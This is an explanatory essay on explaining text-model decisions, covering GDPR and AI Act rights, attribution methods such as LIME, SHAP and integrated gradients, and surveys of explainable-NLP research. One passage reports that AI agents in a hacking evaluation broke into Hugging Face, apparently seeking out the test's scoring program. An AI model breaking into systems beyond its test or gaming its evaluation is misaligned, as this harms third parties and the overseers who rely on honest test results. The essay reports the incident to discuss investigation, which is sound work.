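Companies often refuse to explain a model by claiming it is a trade secret. Under the ruling, such a company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also found that an Austrian rule conflicted with the GDPR because it generally denied access when a trade secret would be endangered. An independent body can therefore see the formula even if CK never does. If that body has both the explanation and the model, it can also check whether the explanation is faithful to the model,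 which CK could not do from even a very clear explanation.

### Article 86 and the delayed AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with decisions in which a human takes part. Under Article 86, people can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the output of systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include software that filters job applications or assesses creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the article would cover a recruiter who rejects applicants because of a system's ranking. The right applies only where other EU law does not already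 provide it.

It would probably not have helped the man arrested over his greeting, even in an EU country. Translation software is not on the list as such, and the Act's preamble gives translating initial documents as an example of a preparatory task with limited risk.

The "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, has made it unclear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties and had its own starting date of 2 August 2026, so on paper the right appears to exist already. A company could object that the article defining a high-risk system is in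 the delayed chapter, so no system legally counts as one until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. A court or further legislation will have to settle the question.

Whoever is correct, the right is weak in practice until then. The delayed duties include keeping logs, giving organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its output, and telling people when it is involved in a decision about them. Without these, a rejected applicant may not know that a system was involved, and the employer may have little information with which to explain the decision. The GDPR still applies in the meantime, but only to decisions that fall under Article 22.

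### What the rules ask for and what methods can supply

France has gone further than the GDPR for decisions by public bodies. A 2016 law entitles citizens to learn how an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, even if the algorithm only assisted an official.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| US credit rules | Refusals of credit | The specific principal reasons |
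| French law of 2016 | Decisions by public bodies that used an algorithm, even as an aid | The algorithm's contribution, the data and its source, the operations, and the parameters (with weights where appropriate) as applied to the person |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data |
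| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with such effects based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The restaurant model's table of weights could satisfy the French rule, but the same disclosure for a language model with billions of weights would be useless to a citizen. The Court of Justice has also said that disclosing a formula is not an explanation. An organisation that uses a language model therefore needs to provide something shorter. The Court requires this explanation to be "intelligible" to the reader and to describe what the model "actually applied", which is close to what researchers call faithfulness. A fluent paragraph written by the language model itself would easily meet the first requirement but might fail the second, and the ruling sets no technical test for detecting that failure.

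The Court's suggestion about changing the data looks more promising. Like deleting "not" from the restaurant review, it works on a black box, because an agency only has to raise the income figure in a credit application and run the model again. If the application has ten fields, the agency can try changing each one. Text is much harder. A CV of 500 words allows 500 deletions of a single word and 124,750 deletions of a pair, and its sentences can also be reworded. Deleting a word can't remove a gap in employment. Somebody has to choose which changes to try and which to report. An employer could truthfully tell a woman that removing her hobbies would have made no difference, without ever testing the effect of removing the word "women's".

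Technical methods also explain less than the rules require. They explain how a system gets from input to output, whereas Article 86 concerns a decision, of which the output may be only one part. If a recruiter rejects every CV rated below three stars, an accurate account of why a CV received two stars only partly explains the rejection. The employer also has to supply the recruiter's rule.

### Has the law driven the research?

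The evidence that law drove the growth of explainability research is a correlation in time plus some researchers' stated motives. Publications multiplied from 2017, between the GDPR's adoption in 2016 and its entry into application in 2018. But DARPA also launched its programme in 2017, and neural networks were displacing readable models throughout these years, which could also explain the growth. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explainable NLP, names compliance among the goals of explainable AI and uses Amazon's tool to argue that transparency is urgent. This shows how researchers justify their work, but not whether they would have done less of it without the law. Legal compliance was also not among the nine goals in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey. Funding records would be better evidence, as would a comparison between research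 on systems that the law covers and research on similar systems that it does not.

### Auditors and investigators

Some legal scholars doubted from the start that explanations to individuals were the right remedy. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that people harmed by a decision mostly want something done about it, and that outside auditors who examine a system's inputs and outputs might achieve more. An auditor could have compared men's and women's scores at Amazon, which no individual applicant could do.

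Demand for explanations has since spread from systems that judge people to systems that take actions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI needed to know why so that it could prevent a repeat, and outsiders needed to know so that they could judge whether its remedies would work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers was at most a secondary aim. This affects the remedy, because locking away the answers would not remove a reason to attack the scoring program.

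These readers need something different from what the GDPR gives CK. They are specialists with time, so an explanation does not have to be concise, but it does have to be faithful. They can study the agents' actions, messages and written reasoning, though the reasoning is not always a faithful record of what produced the behaviour. What needs explaining has also changed. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted several days, and the investigators would have learned very little about why it happened from a score for each word in one message.

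## How is an explanation of a text model's output computed?

Many explanations of a text model's output consist of attribution scores, one number per word for how much that word contributed. In the word-count model, these scores were the terms of the sum. A neural network has no such terms, so explanation methods compute the scores either by changing the text and rerunning the network or by using its parameters. Different methods can give different scores for the same word in the same sentence.

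Suppose a neural classifier gives "The food was not bad" a 0.90 probability of being positive. The table shows invented results for the same sentence without "not", without "bad" and without both. The other three words always stay and get no score, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The food was not bad | 0.90 |
| The food was bad | 0.10 |
| The food was not | 0.55 |
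| The food was | 0.50 |

### Deleting one word at a time

Leave-one-out deletion, the simplest method, scores each word by how much the probability falls when that word is deleted. As before, "not" gets +0.80, and "bad" gets 0.90 − 0.55 = +0.35. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the model, so a 500-word CV takes 501.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from film reviews and measured how much a classifier's log-likelihood for the correct label changed, relative to its original value. Some scores were negative, which means the model did better without the word. One of the lowest was for "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", where a word that usually signals a bad film is part of a recommendation.

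They also trained a program to find the fewest words whose removal changes the model's decision. In the restaurant example, removing "not" is enough. The explanation is a set of words without scores, and it resembles the Court of Justice's suggestion of telling people what change in their data would have changed the outcome. Rationales, by contrast, are parts of the text that are sufficient for the output. Luo and colleagues describe models with a built-in selector that picks out some of the words and a predictor that receives only those.

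### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Training a network already requires gradients for its parameters, and the same calculation can give them for the input. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied this to text. Close to a given word's embedding e, they approximate the model's score for a label as

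S(e) ≈ w · e + b, where w = ∂S/∂e.

This treats the network as linear for very small changes, with w as its weights. The word's saliency is the absolute value of w, which gives one number for each position in the embedding. Researchers then combine those numbers into a single score per word, for instance by averaging them. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the text is.

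It can also be badly misleading. One of the networks in these experiments correctly labelled "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative. The saliency scores were high for the second clause and showed no contribution from "I hate the movie". But the network confidently labelled the second clause as positive when it stood alone, so it must have relied on the first. Li and colleagues suggest that a gradient may be too rough an approximation when the network is far from linear.

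*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output. In its example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Units inside a network can flatten out in the same way, so a word that has already pushed them to their limit may look irrelevant.

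### Integrated gradients

The solution Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to start from a neutral input, called a baseline, and add up the gradients on the way from there to the actual text. For input x, baseline x′ and a network F, the score for position i is

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In practice, a program makes several blends of the baseline and the text, computes the gradient at each, and averages the gradients. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the text and the baseline to get the scores. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the text minus the output for the baseline.

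To see how this works, imagine that "not" and "bad" can each be faded in from strength 0 to strength 1. Call the strengths a and b. The simplest formula that fits all four probabilities in the table is

F = 0.50 + 0.05a − 0.40b + 0.75ab.

The gradient for "bad" is −0.40 + 0.75a, where a rises from 0 to 1 as "not" fades in. At the start, without "not", "bad" lowers the probability at a rate of 0.40. By the end, it raises the probability at a rate of 0.35. If both words fade in together, the average gradient is −0.025 for "bad" and +0.425 for "not". These add up to 0.40, the rise in probability from 0.50 to 0.90. A plain gradient uses only the end of the path, where it is +0.35 for "bad" and +0.80 for "not", the same scores that deleting each word gives. A real network would follow a more complicated curve between the same four points, so its scores would differ from these.

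Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends were usually enough, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. If the scores do not add up to the difference in output, users need more blends.

### LIME

Gradients require access to the network's parameters. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier by imitating it near one input with a simple linear model. For a text, it works like this:

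1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the probability.
3. Give each copy a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from which words are present, using at most K words. It minimises the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the weight of its copy.

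The coefficients of the linear model are the scores. The restaurant example has only four possible copies. Suppose the full text has a weight of 1, the two texts with one word missing have 0.5 each, and the text with both missing has 0.1. The best fit then has coefficients of +0.65 for "not" and +0.20 for "bad", with a constant of zero. It predicts 0.85 for the full text, close to the classifier's 0.90. For "The food was" it predicts 0, but the classifier gives 0.50. This large error has little effect on LIME's fit because that text has so little weight.

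With equal weights for all four texts, the scores become +0.425 and −0.025. The sign for "bad" therefore depends on σ, a setting the reader of the explanation will probably never see.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the user the result. LIME's explanations also depend partly on chance. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns of several sources of uncertainty in them. A text with 20 different words has more than a million possible copies with words removed. If LIME samples 5,000 of them, another run will sample a different 5,000 and may give somewhat different scores.

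LIME also records only whether a word is present, not where it appears. If a review calls the food "not bad" and the service "not good", both uses of "not" share one score.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. When the method is applied to text, the participants are the words and the proceeds are the change in the model's output. The method adds words one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. Because that change depends on which words are already there, the method averages each word's credit over every possible order.

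| Order of joining | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05 | 0.90 − 0.55 = +0.35 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.90 − 0.10 = +0.80 | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 |
| Average | +0.425 | −0.025 |

For a set F of words, the general formula for the score of word i is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over every group S of the other words, f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S join before word i.

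In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee built a method called SHAP on this formula. They show that LIME and several other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus a score for each feature present. They prove that, within this form, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the constant and scores add up to the model's output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

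The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values if those properties matter. But it assumes that f(S) is already defined when some of the words are missing, and for text there is no obvious way to define it.

The exact calculation is also far too slow for most texts. Five words have 32 possible groups, 20 words have over a million, and 200 words have about 10^60. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the scores with the same kind of regression as LIME, but derives the weights from the theory. If s of M words are present, the weight is

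(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of groups of that size. The weight is infinite for the full text and for the text without any of the words, so the linear model must match the classifier exactly on both. For the two-word example, this again gives +0.425 and −0.025.

### Why the scores disagree

Deletion gives "bad" +0.35, and its Shapley value is −0.025. Neither figure is a mistake.

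| Method | What the score measures | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The effect of removing this word alone from the finished sentence | +0.80 | +0.35 |
| LIME, with the weights above | The word's coefficient in a linear imitation that favours texts close to the original | +0.65 | +0.20 |
| Shapley values | The word's average effect over all orders of joining | +0.425 | −0.025 |

Deletion is the right choice for the editor who wants to know whether a label depends on one word. But its scores can't be read as shares of the output, because they add up to 1.15, while removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.40. Shapley values do add up to 0.40, but the score for "bad" averages two large, opposite effects, +0.35 and −0.40. A reader who sees the result, −0.025, would conclude that the word hardly mattered.

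A single score per word cannot express how the classifier handles "not bad". Adding only "not" to "The food was" raises the probability by 0.05, and adding only "bad" lowers it by 0.40. When both are added, their combination contributes a further 0.75 on top of these separate effects. The word-count model failed on "not bad" because it had no term for the pair, and an explanation made only of word scores also lacks one.

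If the booking site has to tell the restaurant's owner how "bad" affected the label, it could truthfully report either that the word counted in her favour or that it counted slightly against her, depending on the method it chose.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on assumptions, such as what an absent feature means, which baseline to compare with, and which altered inputs count as close. In their view, choosing between two conflicting explanations is usually a matter of which assumptions one prefers. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example using the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. If x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and x₂ rises from 0 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit for that rise, while Shapley values divide it equally between the two inputs.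 They call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

Such conflicts are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). They propose that researchers publish their assumptions along with their scores. Readers could then see why two explanations differ, but the restaurant's owner still wouldn't know which one to believe.

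### What makes text harder than tables or images

An analyst can raise the income in a credit application by €100, or slightly darken a pixel in an image, and the result is still plausible. Words cannot be changed by such small amounts, since no word lies a tenth of the way from "not" to "very". Networks represent each word by a number in a vocabulary list, but words with neighbouring numbers may be unrelated. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) therefore call a gradient with respect to that number meaningless.

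Researchers therefore compute gradients on embeddings, which raises other problems. Integrated gradients uses blends of embeddings, most of which correspond to no word. The usual baseline, an embedding of zeros, isn't a valid text either. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Kim and colleagues point out that when a program adds up the scores for the positions in a word's embedding, positive and negative scores may cancel out, leaving a word that matters with a score of zero. Using absolute values avoids this but doesn't show whether the word counted for or against the label.

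Deletion has a different weakness. "The food was bad" is an ordinary sentence, but "The food was not" is a fragment of a kind that may never have appeared in the classifier's training data. The classifier's probability of 0.55 for this fragment might reflect the loss of "bad" or the strangeness of the text. LIME and SHAP depend on such fragments too. Kim and colleagues found the effect even with punctuation. Their classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a score of 0.979 for the predicted label. When they replaced the second comma with a blank symbol, the score fell to 0.890, so the comma appeared to matter.

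They proposed replacing each word with likely alternatives instead of a blank. BERT, a language model that can fill gaps in a sentence, estimates how likely each alternative is in that position. The classifier then scores the sentence with each alternative, and the average of these scores, weighted by likelihood, is used as the score for the text without the word. The alternatives for the comma included "a", which left the score at 0.977, and "not", which lowered it to 0.457 but was much less likely. Across 500 explanations, words that people had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average, compared with 0.175 when blanks were used.

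This is slow because BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 entries and the classifier must run once for each candidate. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of runs by skipping very unlikely candidates. Using likely replacements also changes what the score means. For "The food was ___ bad", the likely candidates include "so" and "really", so the score for "not" compares it with an intensifier rather than with its absence.

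Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of two language models on two classification tasks, removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of each text at random, and measured the models' accuracy. They removed the same words with every method, so any difference in accuracy came from the method. The two best methods were replacing words with a special mask symbol and making the network ignore their positions. Replacing a word's embedding with zeros was up to 10.45 percentage points worse on film reviews. Replacing words with likely alternatives, the remedy from Kim and colleagues, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. The two findings are compatible, since Kim and colleagues mostly replaced one word at a time. When half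 of a review is missing, a language model has to fill in so much text that the result may well express a different opinion.

Hase and colleagues also explain how unfamiliar inputs can affect explanations. If a mask symbol never appeared in training, the model has learned nothing about it, so its response and the resulting explanation may both depend on accidents such as the random numbers from which training began. They propose training the model on both complete texts and texts with most of the words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. However, it produces a new model, so it can't explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

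A model's confidence in its prediction doesn't indicate whether it can interpret the fragment of text it was given. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) describes repeatedly removing the least important word from a text as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Often only one or two words remained and the result looked like nonsense, yet the model was as confident as before. People who saw these fragments did worse at the task than people who saw the full texts.

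Researchers also cannot assume that a network combines words according to the rules of grammar. When Li, Chen and colleagues plotted their network's internal representations in 2015, "not good" lay near the negative words, but so did "not bad", which was closer to them than to the positive words. An explanation that assumes "not" always reverses the meaning of the next word would have been wrong about this network.

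Language models read tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. A model might receive "unappetising" as "un", "appet" and "ising". Deleting "un" leaves "appetising", which is praise, while deleting "ising" leaves "unappet", which isn't a word. With integrated gradients or Shapley values, a program can add the scores of the pieces to get a total for the word, though the Shapley total may differ from the value computed for the whole word. Deletion scores for the pieces don't add up to the effect of deleting the word, just as +0.80 and +0.35 don't add up to the effect of deleting both words.

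### From a label to a written answer

All the calculations so far start from one number, the probability of a label, but a large language model's answer has a separate probability for each token. For translation, Sundararajan and colleagues attributed each output token separately, and in their example the German "Morgen" was attributed mostly to the English "morning". Doing this for a 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer would require 100,000 scores, plus 19,900 for the influence of earlier answer tokens on later ones.

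An explanation of a generated token has to include the tokens generated before it. In 2015, Li and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a sentence word by word and computed the saliency at each step. By the time the network reached "boring", the words it had just written, "plot" and "is", had higher saliency than "boring" in the original sentence. Scoring only the prompt would miss much of this influence.

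A more manageable approach is to score the whole answer with a single number. One option is the probability that the model would give exactly the same answer after a change to the prompt, which is the product of the token probabilities. This treats "The diner was happy" and "The customer liked it" as different answers, even though they make the same claim. Another option is to let the model write a new answer and measure how similar it is in meaning, but then the scores depend on the choice of similarity measure. If a user wants to know about one claim in the answer, a third option is to check only whether the new answer still contains that claim.

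Surveys suggest that this work is still at an early stage, and Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) say so directly in *Explainability of Large Language Models*. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) list 24 explanation methods for language models, of which six are attribution methods. Only two of those six, AML and Progressive Inference, are for models that write text from left to right, as the models behind today's chatbots do. The models listed for them are GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral 7B, which date from 2019 to 2023.

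Progressive Inference uses the model's prediction after each word. A single run provides all these predictions because such a model processes text from left to right. In the restaurant example, the probability is 0.50 after "was", 0.55 after "not" and 0.90 after "bad", so "not" scores +0.05 and "bad" scores +0.35. These scores match one of the two orders in the Shapley table. The method takes very little compute, but it ignores the other order, in which "not" has its largest effect.

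Other researchers reduce the computation by scoring larger units. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues at MIT published in 2024, applies LIME's approach to the documents that a language model uses. It removes random sentences, measures how probable the original answer remains, and fits a linear model with few non-zero coefficients. A few dozen altered versions are enough if most sentences don't affect the answer. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) relies on a similar assumption, that only a few groups of words have a strong joint effect, such as "not" and "bad". It searches for these groups without testing every possible one. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), needs about a tenth as many model runs.

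The table gives the number of runs for a 500-word prompt and for the same prompt divided into 25 sentences, assuming a single number for the whole answer.

| Method | Runs for 500 words | Runs for 25 sentences | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 forwards, 1 backwards | The same | Parameters |
| Integrated gradients | About 20 to 1,000 each way | The same | Parameters |
| Deletion | 501 | 26 | Outputs |
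| LIME, with 5,000 copies | 5,000 | 5,000 or fewer | Outputs |
| Exact Shapley values | About 10^150 | About 34 million | Outputs |

If each word is one token and the answer has 200 tokens, deleting one word at a time requires processing about 350,000 tokens to explain one answer. Deleting one sentence at a time requires only about 18,000, but a sentence's score can't show that the answer depended entirely on the word "not".

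### What outsiders cannot compute

Someone who can use a model only through a company's website or programming interface can't compute gradients or integrated gradients, or use methods that examine the network's internal workings. They also can't blank a word inside the network, as the best options in Hase and colleagues' comparison may require, or retrain the model to handle missing words.

Deletion, LIME and Kernel SHAP are still possible in principle because they need only outputs, but in practice those outputs must include probabilities. Many commercial services return just the text, or give probabilities only for the tokens the model chose. The user then has to estimate the probability of "positive" by requesting many answers to each altered prompt and counting how often that label appears. In the restaurant example, which has only two words to explain, even 100 answers to each of the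 four texts would leave a standard error of about 0.04 in the Shapley value for "bad", which is larger than the value itself. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take almost 7,000 answers in total.

Outsiders also can't delete the hidden instructions that companies often put in front of a user's prompt. If the booking site instructed its model to give new restaurants the benefit of the doubt, that instruction could be the main reason for a favourable label, and no change to the visible review would reveal it. A rejected job applicant like Derek Mobley can test even less, because he can't run the employer's software at all.

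## How far has the research come, by its own counts?

If explainable NLP were a mature field, its researchers would mostly agree on what their main terms mean and test explanations in comparable ways. They would also have evidence from the people the explanations are for, and those people would be using the results.

Researchers who work on explanations have mostly had no standard score for comparing their work. Machine translation researchers have long reported BLEU, which measures how closely a system's wording matches a human translation. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that people don't always prefer the system with the higher BLEU score. But BLEU is still useful, because a team that reports it on shared texts can show whether its system beats last year's by that measure.

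### What 50 papers contained

Danilevsky and colleagues believed theirs was the first survey of explainable AI devoted to NLP. They sorted 50 papers from seven years of the main NLP conferences, and at least two people analysed each paper.

Of the 50 papers, 46 gave local explanations and only four gave global ones. Few of the papers would have helped the developer of the restaurant model, who needs to know how many other reviews a fault affects. Twenty-nine papers used feature importance, which mostly means attribution scores. In 22 of those, the model produced the scores while making its prediction, often as attention weights.

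The figures on testing are worse. In 32 of the 50 papers, the researchers did not evaluate their explanations at all or did so only informally, typically by discussing how well a few examples matched human intuition. In 12 they compared the explanations with a "ground truth", such as words that people had marked as important. In nine they asked people to judge the explanations, and the number of judges ranged from one to 25. (Some papers used more than one approach, so the figures add up to 53.)

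Even the 12 comparisons with ground truth provide little evidence about faithfulness. In the example of the network that relies only on the word "food", human annotators would still mark "not" and "bad". An unfaithful explanation that highlights those two words would therefore score well, while the faithful one, which highlights only "food", would score zero. Informal inspection also favors explanations that match human reasoning over those that match the network's.

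Danilevsky and colleagues named three gaps. First, researchers needed clearer terms, including what counts as an explanation and for whom. For example, the survey leaves open whether a model that answers a maths problem by writing a short program, and shows the program but not how it produced it, is explainable, or explainable only to some users. Second, researchers needed more and better evaluation, especially with people. Without standard measures of an explanation's quality, they could not settle whether explainability reduces accuracy, as assumed in DARPA's graph. Third, they had to question more closely whether a claimed explanation was true of the model, a property the survey calls fidelity, meaning faithfulness.

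### Have the tests improved?

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) made a broader count in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, for images and tables as well as text, at 12 major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. About 58 percent included a quantitative test, and 22 percent included a study with users. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5 percent of all the papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

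The share of papers with only anecdotes fell over the years and the share with quantitative tests rose slightly, which Nauta and colleagues take as a sign that the field was maturing. But the share with user studies stayed at around 20 percent.

Quantitative tests are also not standardized. Nauta and colleagues distinguish 12 qualities that an explanation can have, such as correctness (faithfulness), compactness and coherence (agreement with what people already believe). Of the roughly 180 papers with a quantitative test, 73 measured only one of the 12, often coherence. The survey catalogues 29 kinds of test that need no users, so two teams could each choose a respectable one and still have no result in common.

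*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to settle what explanations are for before inventing more ways to produce them. It includes a newer count, covering 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Researchers proposed a new method in 77 percent of the papers. They claimed to have tested faithfulness in 56 percent, which suggests that the warnings of 2020 had some effect. But they formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve in only 11 percent, and included a user study in only 11 percent. Overall trends were similar in papers from ACL, one of the main NLP conferences.

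These figures are rough because they come from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the papers and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22. That is just over one check per question, and a 12 percent error rate is large relative to a finding of 11 percent. The model also recorded only what each paper claimed, so a paper counted as having "tested faithfulness" may have used a weak test.

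### One in five, or fewer than one in 100?

The lowest figure for user studies comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), which found human studies in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7 percent. This seems impossible to reconcile with the other surveys.

| Survey | Papers counted | Share with human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
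| Danilevsky and colleagues | 50 on explainable NLP, from the main NLP conferences | 18% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, from 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability, from three machine learning conferences, 2023–2024 | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with certain keywords, from the Scopus database | 0.7% |

Most of the difference comes from how Suh and colleagues searched. They counted every paper whose title or abstract contains a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning", excluding reviews and non-English papers, and found 18,254. They did not check that each paper proposed a way of explaining a model, so a paper that only ran SHAP on hospital records could be included.

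They then searched the same titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user interview", and found 253 papers. They read those, set aside 16 as off topic, and found human studies in 128 of the remaining 237, or 54 percent. They did not read the other 18,001, so a paper that described its human study only in the body counted as having none. The search terms also left out the word "study", so the search would have missed an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 nurses" unless it also used one of the listed phrases.

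Danilevsky and colleagues, by contrast, read all 50 of their papers and counted any human evaluation they found. The 9 in 50 and the 0.7 percent therefore differ in both what was counted and which papers were included, so comparing them can't show that the field got worse. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search missed nine studies in ten, the true share would be only 7 percent. That may be right for everything that mentions explainable AI, but for papers that propose or study explanation methods at major conferences, somewhere between one in ten and one in five is a better estimate. The lists that Nauta and Moshkovitz and their colleagues used leave out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

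The 2025 paper may be more useful for its description of how the 128 studies were done. In 13, the researchers did not report how many people took part. Others relied on two or three experts, and many recruited college students to judge systems meant for pilots or doctors. Many evaluations simply asked participants whether they found something explainable, yes or no, or whether they preferred it to an alternative with obvious mistakes. A better search would find more studies, but many of them would probably have the same weaknesses.

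### What the words mean

The surveys also differ in what they count as explainability. Nauta and colleagues treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as the same thing, partly to avoid missing papers. Cynthia Rudin instead distinguishes interpretable models, which are designed so that people can read them, from explanations, which are added to black boxes afterwards. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues proposed an audience-based definition in 2019, but it did not end the disagreement.

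Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked 15 people who work with or study these methods what "interpretability" and "explainability" meant. Seven considered the terms interchangeable. Ten said that interpretability concerns a model's inner workings, and ten said that explainability concerns the reasons for its outputs. Most of the interviewees would use "interpretability" for research into what a group of neurons in a finished network does, whereas Rudin would class that research with explanations of black boxes. The academic researchers' usage varied more than the practitioners'.

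In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found 160 papers on "interpretability and analysis" at two NLP conferences in 2023, more than three times as many as Danilevsky and colleagues had collected from seven years. Part of the difference is growth, but the two counts also use different definitions. Mosbach and colleagues include any work that aims at a deeper understanding of how language models behave, while the earlier survey covers only explanations of a model's results for the people who use them.

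Only about one paper in nine formally defines what its explanations must achieve. This is more worrying than the disagreement over terms, which would do little harm if every paper had such a definition. For example, a team could specify that a reader of its explanations should be able to predict how the model would respond to a changed sentence. Other researchers could then check whether the explanations meet that standard, whether the team calls its work "interpretability" or something else.

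### What practitioners report

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people, all of whom had used LIME, SHAP or both. Eleven said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

That percentage may not hold for experts in general. The researchers approached 94 experts through earlier contacts, referrals and searches on sites such as LinkedIn. Fourteen agreed to take part, and one of those recommended a fifteenth. People with complaints may have been more or less willing to talk than others. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 15 would be compatible with a true share from about 48 to 89 percent. The researchers warn against generalising from their percentages. The interviews ran from December 2023 to September 2024, and most of the uses people described were classification tasks, so they provide little evidence about explaining chatbots.

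The reasons the industry interviewees gave are more informative than the percentage. Some methods used too much memory or were too slow for a live system, and some software libraries were no longer maintained. Explanations that made sense to an engineer confused clients, and an engineer explaining a model of medical texts might not understand the explanations either. Good explanations were harder to get for languages other than English. Like the restaurant owner with her two scores for "bad", several interviewees had no way to tell which of two conflicting explanations was better.

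Moshkovitz and colleagues got a more favourable answer when they asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Fifteen said that explanation methods had helped significantly, and 11 said that they had helped moderately. This is consistent with the less favourable result, because a method can help someone find a bug without doing everything they wanted. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research has found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

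Their other answers give reason to doubt that enthusiasm, because they had often adopted explanations without knowing whether they were true. Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Eighteen had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular, while only ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. The 24 who used feature attribution used 16 different techniques among them.

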